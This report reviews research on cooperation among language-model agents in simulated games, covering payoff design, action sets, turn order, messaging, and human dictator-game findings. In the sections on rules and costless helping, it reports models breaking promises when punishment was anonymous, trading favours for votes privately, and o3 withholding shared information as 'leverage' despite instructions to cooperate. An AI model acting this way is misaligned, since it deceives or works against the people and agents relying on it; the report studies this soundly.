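# How available actions, turn order and messaging shape cooperation in simulated multi-agent environments

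## Social dilemmas and the rules an environment designer sets

In the study of AI agents, a sandbox is a simulated environment where agents interact under rules that an experimenter has written. The agents may be people at computer screens, programs that learn by trial and error, or language models. Researchers use sandboxes to see how agents treat one another when their interests partly conflict. Many of these studies report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent chose the move that helps the group over the move that helps only itself. This rate matters more as language models begin to deal with other agents on someone's behalf. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, points to business decisions, financial trading and commerce between agents as areas where developers are building such systems.

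Sandboxes differ greatly in how detailed they are. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) uses a small grid world where agents gather food, trade tokens and die when their food runs out. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent generates uses up the resource that keeps it alive. Much other research uses far simpler games, in which two agents each pick one of two moves for perhaps ten rounds. Simple games are useful because an experimenter can calculate what a purely self-interested player should do and compare it with what the agents did.

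Most of these games are social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate.

### Three games

The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment on it in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent. In the general version each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses), and the payoffs have standard names: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the game looks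 like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) produce the same dilemma.

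The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a convention. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) all use them. When the game repeats, steady cooperation is the best the pair can do, because it earns each player 3 a round, while taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5.

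Other experimenters use different payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0, so defecting always gains an agent exactly one point. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, use 10, 7, 0 and 0, the values of an earlier experiment with people. With these payoffs, an agent facing a defector scores 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperation rates reported for the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come from games with quite different incentives to defect.

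The stag hunt changes the order of the payoffs so that R is larger than T. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average against a certain 3, so cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks p is above three quarters. An agent that hunts hare may do so because it doubts its partner, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma an agent does better by defecting whatever it expects its partner to do. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check on their other games and found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly missed the better outcome.

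For larger groups the standard case is the public goods game, in which players put tokens into a shared pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and all members receive equal shares whether they gave or not. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, use groups of five, with 20 tokens per agent each round and a multiplier of 1.6. An agent that gives c tokens ends the round with

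payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total given by all five) ÷ 5.

Each token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, and a fifth of that is 0.32. The giver thus hands over one token and gets 0.32 back, a loss of 0.68, while the other four receive 0.32 each and the group as a whole gains 0.6. If every agent gives either everything or nothing, the results include these:

| Who gives all 20 tokens | Pot after multiplying | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
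|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 160 | 32 | – |
| Four of five | 128 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| One of five | 32 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| None | 0 | – | 20 |

If one agent stops giving while the other four continue, this free rider's payoff rises from 32 to 45.6. Each giver's payoff drops from 32 to 25.6, and the group's total falls from 160 to 148. If all five stop giving, each ends with 20.

Tewolde and colleagues state that the dilemma exists as long as the multiplier is between one and the number of players. If the multiplier is below one, giving reduces the group's total payoff. If it is above the number of players, each token given returns more than one token to the giver, so a selfish agent gives everything. Within those limits, a designer can change the temptation to keep tokens by changing the group size. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token given returns 0.32 to the giver in a group of five, 0.4 in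 a group of four and 0.8 in a pair.

### Equilibrium and conditional cooperation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation in the single-round prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In the five-agent public goods game, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. An agent that gave its 20 tokens alone would end up with 6.4 instead of 20.

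People often depart from the equilibrium predicted for players who care only about their own payoff and reason correctly about it. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students in Zurich played a single round in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table decided the contribution of one randomly drawn member of each group, so the entries could affect how much real money students earned. A selfish player should write zero in every line, and 13 students did. But 22 students, half the sample, wrote amounts that rose with what the others gave. Six more matched the others up to about ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

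A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates if it sees others cooperate or expects them to, and the 22 students fit that description. Most of them gave somewhat less than the average contribution they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that this explains why contributions often decline in repeated public goods games. People start by giving a fair amount, then respond to each round by giving a little less than the others gave.

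Language models do not reliably share the pattern. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round public goods game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family, all small and old by current standards. Human players in the matching experiments start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested directly for conditional cooperation by placing models in a network and measuring how the chance of cooperating changed with the share of neighbours who had cooperated the round before. The model closest to the human average, Llama 4, reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of cooperation seen in people. But its individual responses were often steeper than the human ones, and on a regular grid the response after a defection sloped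 the opposite way from people's.

A conditional cooperator's cooperation rate depends on how its partners behave. The same agent may give every round among generous partners whose moves it can see, and nothing among free riders. Which moves it can see depends on how the experimenter has built the environment.

### One round for a language-model agent

For a language model, the environment consists of text. A program runs the game in a loop. It writes a prompt for each agent, sends it to the model, converts the reply into a move, works out the payoffs and adds the result to a history that goes into the next prompt.

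In their prompt, Pal and colleagues tell the agent that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds, that each can choose L or R, and that neither will know the other's choice when deciding. The prompt lists the points for all four combinations and reports what each agent chose and earned in the previous round. The agent is asked to answer with a single letter and no explanation. L means cooperate and R means defect, though neither word appears in the prompt. If one agent answers L and the other R, a program running a live match gives the first 0 points and the second 5, then includes these choices and points in the next prompts.

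Larger games run the same way but have more to track. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, query three agents in each round of a public goods game, translate their replies into "Contribute" or "Keep", and store all the moves and payoffs together. Seyedin and colleagues have their agents answer in JSON, a machine-readable text format, with separate fields for reasoning, a public message, a private message, a contribution and a vote.

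In such a set-up, the model's only memory between queries is what the program puts back into the prompt, so the designer controls how much it remembers. Pal and colleagues supply the last round in their first experiment, Tewolde and colleagues supply the last three in their main repeated games, and Seyedin and colleagues include the full history. Designers also choose the names of the moves. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call them GREEN and BROWN to reduce the chance that a model recognises the prisoner's dilemma and answers from what it has read about the game. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses "Cooperate" and "Defect", names the game in its first line and suggests well-known strategies to consider.

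### Action set, turn structure and messaging

The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of group dilemmas describes three simplifications in textbook games: each player has only two moves, everyone moves at once and the game lasts one round. It adds that relaxing any of these may make cooperation possible. Its example is a lakeside owner who decides each month how much fertiliser to use after seeing what the neighbours did and how the lake responded. A sandbox designer has to make choices like these before sending the first prompt, and three of them are closely tied to cooperation.

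The action set is the list of moves an agent is allowed to make. The same game can have different action sets. Seyedin and colleagues let agents give any amount from 0 to 20 tokens, while Huynh and colleagues let them give only all or nothing. A designer can also add moves that the basic game lacks, such as paying to punish a free rider, handing the decision to a mediator or signing a contract.

Turn structure sets whether agents move simultaneously or in order, and what each has seen before moving. A program may query models one after another, but their moves still count as simultaneous if no agent learns another's choice before making its own. Fischbacher and colleagues used both arrangements in one round. Three members of each group chose their contributions without knowing what the others gave, and the fourth member's contribution depended on the average of those three.

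Messaging rules set who may talk to whom, and when. In the experiments of Seyedin and colleagues, a few sentences in the prompt set these rules. One version tells agents that they cannot communicate, and another lets each send one public message and one private message before contributing. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that agents lose no payoff by sending them and are not bound by what they say. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares people with language models under the same rules and available actions, but the two groups communicated differently. The people spoke aloud and marked each remark as one of six types, while the models decided at every step whether to send a message.

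If a designer removes "defect" from the prisoner's dilemma and changes nothing else, every agent cooperates in 100% of rounds, whether it is a model trained to be helpful, a model instructed to exploit its partner, or a script that picks moves at random. The perfect score gives no information about the agent, because no other score was possible. Adding a fine for defectors, letting the second player see the first player's move, or opening a chat before the choice also changes what agents can do or know. If cooperation rises after such a change, researchers cannot tell from the cooperation rate alone how much of the rise came from the new rules and how much from the agent.

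## Three views of what a cooperation score measures

Researchers explain cooperation rates in three ways. Some attribute them mainly to the environment, because the same agents behave differently when the payoffs or available moves change (the "rules view"). Others attribute them mainly to the model, because different models behave differently in the same environment (the "model view"). A few point to the prompt's wording, which may suggest a familiar type of game and bring out whatever behaviour the model has learned to associate with it (the "wording view"). These labels are this report's own. The researchers do not sort themselves this way, and most of their experiments bear on more than one view.

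### The rules view

An agent that tries to score as many points as possible will cooperate when cooperating earns it more and defect when it doesn't. If most agents are like this, a low cooperation rate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma mostly reflects the game's payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They told each agent to maximise its own points and first ran their social dilemmas without extra features. The recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. They then added features such as mediators and contracts to the same games. With contracts, the groups captured about 80% of the possible gain from cooperating, up from 7% in the original games. In both settings, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated for the same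 reason they had earlier defected.

Seyedin and colleagues extend the argument to honesty, which they say "behaves more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait". In their public goods game, a manager can punish workers. GPT-4o broke none of its promises about contributions when everyone could see the punishments, but broke 2.4% of them when punishment was anonymous. Three models that had never privately traded favours for votes began to do so once the manager's job came with a salary.

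The salary result is more convincing than the one about promises. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition and reported no measure of variation, so a rise from zero to 2.4% could be noise. Two of their six models also barely reacted to anonymity. DeepSeek V3 kept its promises in every condition, and Qwen Plus broke about a fifth of its promises whether or not punishment was public.

Rules can also matter without determining the score. Tewolde and colleagues prove that several of their added features can make full cooperation an equilibrium, but the features differed greatly in how much cooperation they produced. Something about the agents must explain why they reached the cooperative equilibrium in some cases but not others.

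### The model view

The simplest evidence for the model view comes from giving many models the same games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and gave the full history so far. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, and changed the letters between trials so that a preference for one letter would not affect the averages.

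Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models were much more alike in games where players gain by matching each other's choices, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general difference in ability to understand games would probably have shown up in those games too.

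| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

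The table shows that the most cooperative models cooperate selectively. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its partner had cooperated and almost never did after a defection. Its overall rate therefore depends heavily on its partners, and Affonso did not give all models the same ones. The nine most expensive models played only against scripts, such as one that always defects and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The 16 cheaper models also played against each other, and some of them hardly ever cooperated.

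This affects one of Affonso's main comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 39.8% of the time, and Affonso takes the gap between it and the larger Claude models as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But Haiku's partner had defected in the previous round about half the time, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6. If Opus had kept the response rates in the table but met defection as often as Haiku did, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first. Haiku's figure for those rounds is 37%. The gap shrinks from about 31 points to 12. (The correction is rough, because a partner that copies moves will defect more against an agent that defects more.)

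More cooperative partners would hardly have raised GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated. The difference between GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 is the strongest support in Affonso's data for the model view.

Affonso also concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. This fits the four larger Claude models, which all scored between 69% and 71.5%, but it fits other developers poorly. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%. Rates also changed a lot between versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.7%, about 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro. If cooperation is a trait of the model, it is specific to each version,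 and researchers have to measure it again when a new one is released.

The models also differ in the final round. A self-interested player defects in round 10 because there is no future cooperation to lose. Backward induction extends this reasoning from the last round to the first. If both players will defect in round 10 anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round 9 and in none in round 10. It did not follow backward induction, which would have meant defecting throughout, but its behaviour makes sense against a partner like tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, the most a player can earn against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten rounds.

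Claude Opus 4.6 gave up those two points more often than not. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not apply backward induction to these choices. The result is also based on just 72 games, because each of the expensive models played each script only once per game.

### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a model that defects may just be following the incentives. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out that explanation in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by building an environment where agents lose nothing by helping others.

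Ten copies of the same model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information are divided among the agents, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. A public directory lists who holds what, and agents can make as many requests and send as many pieces as they like. The sender keeps a copy of anything it sends, so sharing never reduces its own earnings. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others.

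The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for and submit each task when it is complete. A simple script that did this completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many and OpenAI's o3 only 17%, well below the weaker o3-mini's 50%. Across the eight models, performance barely correlated with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, though Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, also found that reasoning models cooperated less than models without explicit reasoning.

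A low score could mean that agents refused to help or that they were bad at the task. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program sent all the necessary requests, leaving agents to decide whether to answer them. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, leaving agents to ask for information and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a share of what the script achieved.

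| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

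Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when nothing was automated, but for opposite reasons. Flash shared information readily but was poor at collecting what it needed. When the program answered every request, o3 did almost as well as the script, so it understood the task and did badly because it shared too little. The private notes that agents wrote each round support this reading. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one, it called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market and nothing to bargain for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

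Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same group as o3, but the evidence is weaker for o3-mini. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding language. Its output fell by two thirds when the program took over the requests, even though this should have made its job easier. It also submitted a much smaller share of the tasks it could complete. It may have struggled to handle so many automatic messages rather than chosen to withhold information. The test with automated requests therefore measures more than willingness to help.

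The experiment poses a problem for the strict form of the rules view. A purely self-interested agent has nothing to gain or lose by sharing, so we can't predict from the payoffs alone whether it will share. The agents also had the same instructions, yet the outcomes ranged from 6% to 79%.

These differences between models could change, however. When the researchers changed the rules to pay senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. When they instead added the three-step policy to the prompt and kept the payoffs the same, o3's output rose to 63 tasks and GPT-5-mini's rose from 79 to 157. The payment worked better than the added text for o3, but not for GPT-5-mini.

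### The wording view

In the wording view, a language model recognises the type of situation a prompt describes and responds as it has learned to respond to that type. The actual incentives may have little effect on its response. Teo makes the most direct case for this view, in a single-author working draft that covers only the Qwen 2.5 family.

Teo used a public goods game in which four players each had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every player. One prompt said the game would last ten rounds. Another said it had no fixed end and would continue after each round with a probability of 80%.

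In theory, this difference determines whether giving can be an equilibrium. If all four players give everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. A player who keeps its tokens while the other three give earns 44, a gain of 12. If the others respond by never giving again, everyone earns 20 a round, so the free rider loses 12 in every later round. With an 80% chance of continuing, there are four later rounds on average, for an expected loss of 48. Giving can therefore be an equilibrium. In the ten-round game it can't, because self-interested players keep their tokens in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too.

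The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Instruction tuning trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. Smaller models and models without this training showed no such difference. On its own, the result could mean that the model calculates or that it has learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation.

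To tell these apart, Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt. A calculating, self-interested player should now give nothing, and people typically give less. The 32-billion-parameter model kept giving its usual amount at all but one setting of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Teo dismisses the exception as noise and concludes that the model gives a fixed amount suited to the general type of game, without working out where it is in the game.

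That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is weak. The final-round prompt printed in the draft describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final round. If the prompts used in the test had the same mismatch, a model might have ignored the announcement because it contradicted the rest of the text. Larger models also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, switched completely to defection in round 10. Teo accepts this and suggests that reasoning about the end of a game may appear only in models larger than those tested.

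Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in their repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when they set the chance of another round to 70%, 80% or 90%. This provides less further support than it seems to, because a model that calculated correctly could also have behaved the same way at all three values. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point now and can lose one point in every later round. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%, as it was in all three cases. A value below 50% would have been a better test.

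Other changes of wording had little effect. Teo rewrote the introduction to describe the players as teammates or as rivals and found no significant average effect of either version, although larger models opened with smaller contributions when the text was competitive. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that the other players were people, AI systems or a mixture, and cooperation changed by less than five percentage points in five of six models. So if wording drives behaviour, a friendly or hostile tone isn't enough. The wording that mattered most described how the game worked or what the agent should do, as with Teo's open-ended game and the three-step policy that doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

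On the wording view, large comparisons of models also have a weakness. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the agent's assigned personality, but did not run these variations at scale. The ranking of the 25 models therefore comes from one style of prompt, and nobody knows how much it would change under another.

### The same average from different behaviour

All three views are attempts to explain a cooperation rate, but very different behaviour can produce the same rate. Suppose 100 agents cooperate 30% of the time. Each agent may have a 30% chance of cooperating every time it chooses, or 30 agents may always cooperate while the other 70 never do. A new rule could affect these two populations differently.

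Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. They gave nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) the same networked prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment. Each round, every agent made one choice that applied to all its neighbours in the network. The models cooperated at markedly different rates under the same rules, which supports the model view. A smaller comparison also supports it, since versions of Llama altered to remove their trained refusals behaved differently from the originals. Giving the agents short backstories, such as being a student, changed little.

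The researchers chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was closest to the human one, so its good match on averages is less impressive. On a regular grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Individual agents were much less like individual people. On the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among copies of Llama 4. On a second, less regular network, the standard deviations were closer, at 16 and 15 points. Even there, Llama 4 matched the distribution of individual human rates less well than a simulated population in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability as the human average.

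Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random. On the fixed networks, round-to-round changes in cooperation then followed the human pattern more closely. The agents still responded to their neighbours differently from humans. A designer who tested a new rule on this population could therefore estimate the starting level of cooperation roughly correctly but mispredict how the rule would change it.

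### What each view predicts

The views lead to different predictions when a designer adds something to a game. A prediction from the rules view requires an assumption about the agents' goals, and the simplest is that each agent tries to get points for itself.

| Addition | Rules view | Model view | Wording view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to punish others | More cooperation if agents expect fines larger than the gain from free riding | Some models punish free riders or respond to the threat; others do neither | The name and description of the action matter more than the size of the fine |
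| Moving second, after seeing the first move | No change in a single-round prisoner's dilemma; more cooperation in a stag hunt | Models that reciprocate match a cooperative first move; habitual defectors exploit it | Text that says another player has already moved has an effect even if it hides the move |
| Sending messages before choosing | No change in a single-round prisoner's dilemma; possibly more cooperation in a stag hunt | Some models keep their promises and trust others'; some do not | An invitation to talk has an effect even if no useful message arrives |

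The rules view lets us calculate how much punishment would deter free riding. In the five-agent public goods game, a free rider among four full givers gains 13.6 tokens. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, the others must spend at least five whole tokens between them to make free riding a loss. In a single round, though, a self-interested agent would not spend even one, since it would get nothing back. The threat works only if punishing benefits the punisher, for example by making others contribute in later rounds.

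The effect of turn order depends on which game the agents are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player scores more by defecting, even after a cooperative first move, and the first player can foresee this and defects too. In the stag hunt, a second player who sees the first choose stag can score 4 by joining in and only 3 by hunting hare, so the first player can safely choose stag. If moving in sequence raised cooperation equally in both games, self-interest could not explain it.

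Because messages neither bind the sender nor change the payoffs, a self-interested agent in the prisoner's dilemma can promise to cooperate and then defect, so its partner has no reason to believe it. In the stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag wants to do the same, so a message can help the two settle on the better outcome. To test the wording view, a designer could open a channel and deliver only random text. If cooperation rose as much as it does with real messages, the agents would be reacting to the presence of a chat rather than to anything they had learned from each other.

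## Which actions exist and what counts as cooperating

An agent can only do what its environment allows, so the list of actions limits what an experiment can show. Experiments with people have also found that adding an action changes how often they choose the actions they already had.

### Giving when taking is possible

The best evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides some money and the other has no say. Researchers often use it to measure generosity, though it isn't a social dilemma because the total is fixed. Typically, more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money.

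List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether this generosity depends on the available options. Every student received $5, and each dictator received another $5. In the baseline version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. In two other versions, dictators could also take money from their partner, $1 in one version and up to $5 in the other. In the last version, dictators could again take up to $5, but both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

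| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose a dictator cares only about how much each player ends up with, and prefers giving $1 to giving nothing. The chance to take $1 doesn't change the result of either choice, so this dictator should still prefer giving $1 to giving nothing. But the share of givers fell by 36 percentage points when taking $1 became possible, while List's averages imply that only about a fifth of dictators took the dollar. Many of the others must have switched from giving something to doing nothing, an option they'd had all along. (The sizes are rough, since different students played each version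 and the baseline had only 24 dictators.)

List speculates that the available options change what counts as acceptable. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice in the baseline game, but it looks moderate once dictators can also take money. Dictators still did not become purely selfish. When they had earned the money, two thirds neither gave nor took.

Nicholas Bardsley had earlier found a similar drop in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2013) re-ran a large meta-analysis that had found no significant effect of adding a taking option. After correcting how the meta-analysis coded these experiments, they found that the option clearly reduced giving.

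Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when the game asked how much to take, and 27.5% when it asked how much to give, although the choice was the same. A designer who renames "give" as "take" may therefore see more generosity, whereas adding "take" as an extra action will probably reduce it.

These results fit poorly with the simplest form of the rules view. A purely self-interested dictator would give nothing in the baseline game and take as much as possible in the others, and most people did neither. The rules changed behaviour, but this seems to be partly because players took them as a sign of what kind of situation they were in, which is how prompts work according to the wording view.

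### Language models in the dictator game

In the closest language-model test, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. GPT-4 predicted that 77.4% would give something in standard games, but only 55.5% in games with a taking option. It was right that people give less when they can take, but it overestimated the amounts. In the games with taking, it predicted an average gift of about 18% of the stake, while people on average took about 17%.

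GPT-4 is now an old model, and predicting that other people will give less is different from giving less yourself. Several experiments have models play the dictator, but don't let them take anything from the other player. Li and Shirado ask a model how many of its 100 points, if any, it will give to a partner who has none. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses stakes of $5 to $15 and lets the model give any whole-dollar amount, including zero. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to divide $100.

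A model that gives $30 of its $100 may care about the other player, or it may be avoiding the most selfish option available. Allowing answers from −100 to 100, where a negative number takes money from the other player, would help separate these explanations. If the model then stopped giving, as most of List's students did, the original $30 would be poor evidence of generosity.

### Removing the uncooperative choice

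The taking option let agents do something worse than they could without it. A designer can also remove the act that would have revealed an uncooperative agent. Yadav and colleagues did this deliberately by having a program answer all requests for information. Agents could no longer withhold anything, and o3, which had shared too little when it could refuse, came second of the eight models. Someone who saw only this version would conclude that o3 was very cooperative.

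Most sandboxes also lack a way to leave. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found in 2012 that some people give money when they have to play a dictator game, but avoid the game if they can collect the full amount without playing. These people mind refusing to share when asked more than they mind keeping the money, so they look generous in an experiment that gives them no way to leave.

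In a group game, leaving also has different consequences from free riding. In the five-agent public goods game, if four agents give everything and the fifth free rides, the four end with 25.6 tokens each. If the fifth can instead leave with its 20 tokens and give up its share of the pot, the other four split the pot among themselves and end with 32 each. The fifth agent contributes nothing either way, but only free riding makes the others worse off. If an experiment forces every agent to stay, researchers can't distinguish an agent that wants to exploit the group from one that would rather not take part.

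Prompts often also restrict the form of a language model's answer. The dictator game prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* requires a whole number and no other text, so a model can't object to the task or ask who the other player is without breaking the format. If it does, the experimenter must discard the answer, ask again or count it as zero, and this choice could change the average.

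### Two choices or many

Offering agents only two choices can turn a small difference in willingness to give into the largest possible difference in the cooperation score. Suppose each agent has 20 tokens and must give all or none of them. If every agent would have given 12 and rounds up, the game records full cooperation, but if every agent would have given 8 and rounds down, it records none.

Many language-model experiments offer only two choices. Li and Shirado let models give any number of points in their dictator game, but reduce the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game to Option A or Option B. With only two choices, a model's preference for one label directly affects its score. Option A means cooperate in Li and Shirado's two-choice games, but defect in the prisoner's dilemma of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. A model that favoured the first letter would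 therefore look cooperative in one study and selfish in the other. Affonso avoided this problem by swapping the letters between trials.

Some experiments with people have tested whether the number of available choices affects cooperation. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, found that groups of four cooperated more in a public goods game when they had fewer choices. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine, and players could change their choice at any moment. When players could only cooperate or defect, cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. Participants who could cooperate partially, using a slider, cooperated much less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that partial cooperation led to escalating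 conflict instead of gradually building trust.

Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022), in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, found the opposite among strangers. In each round of their game, one player could spend up to six points to give a partner a benefit worth two and a half times as much. Some participants could spend only zero or six, while others could choose any amount in half-point steps. In groups of twelve, where people met random partners and couldn't see their past behaviour, the finer choices reduced the number of people who never helped anyone. Cooperation rose by roughly half in some versions, but not when small efforts produced little benefit. The finer choices had no effect in fixed pairs.

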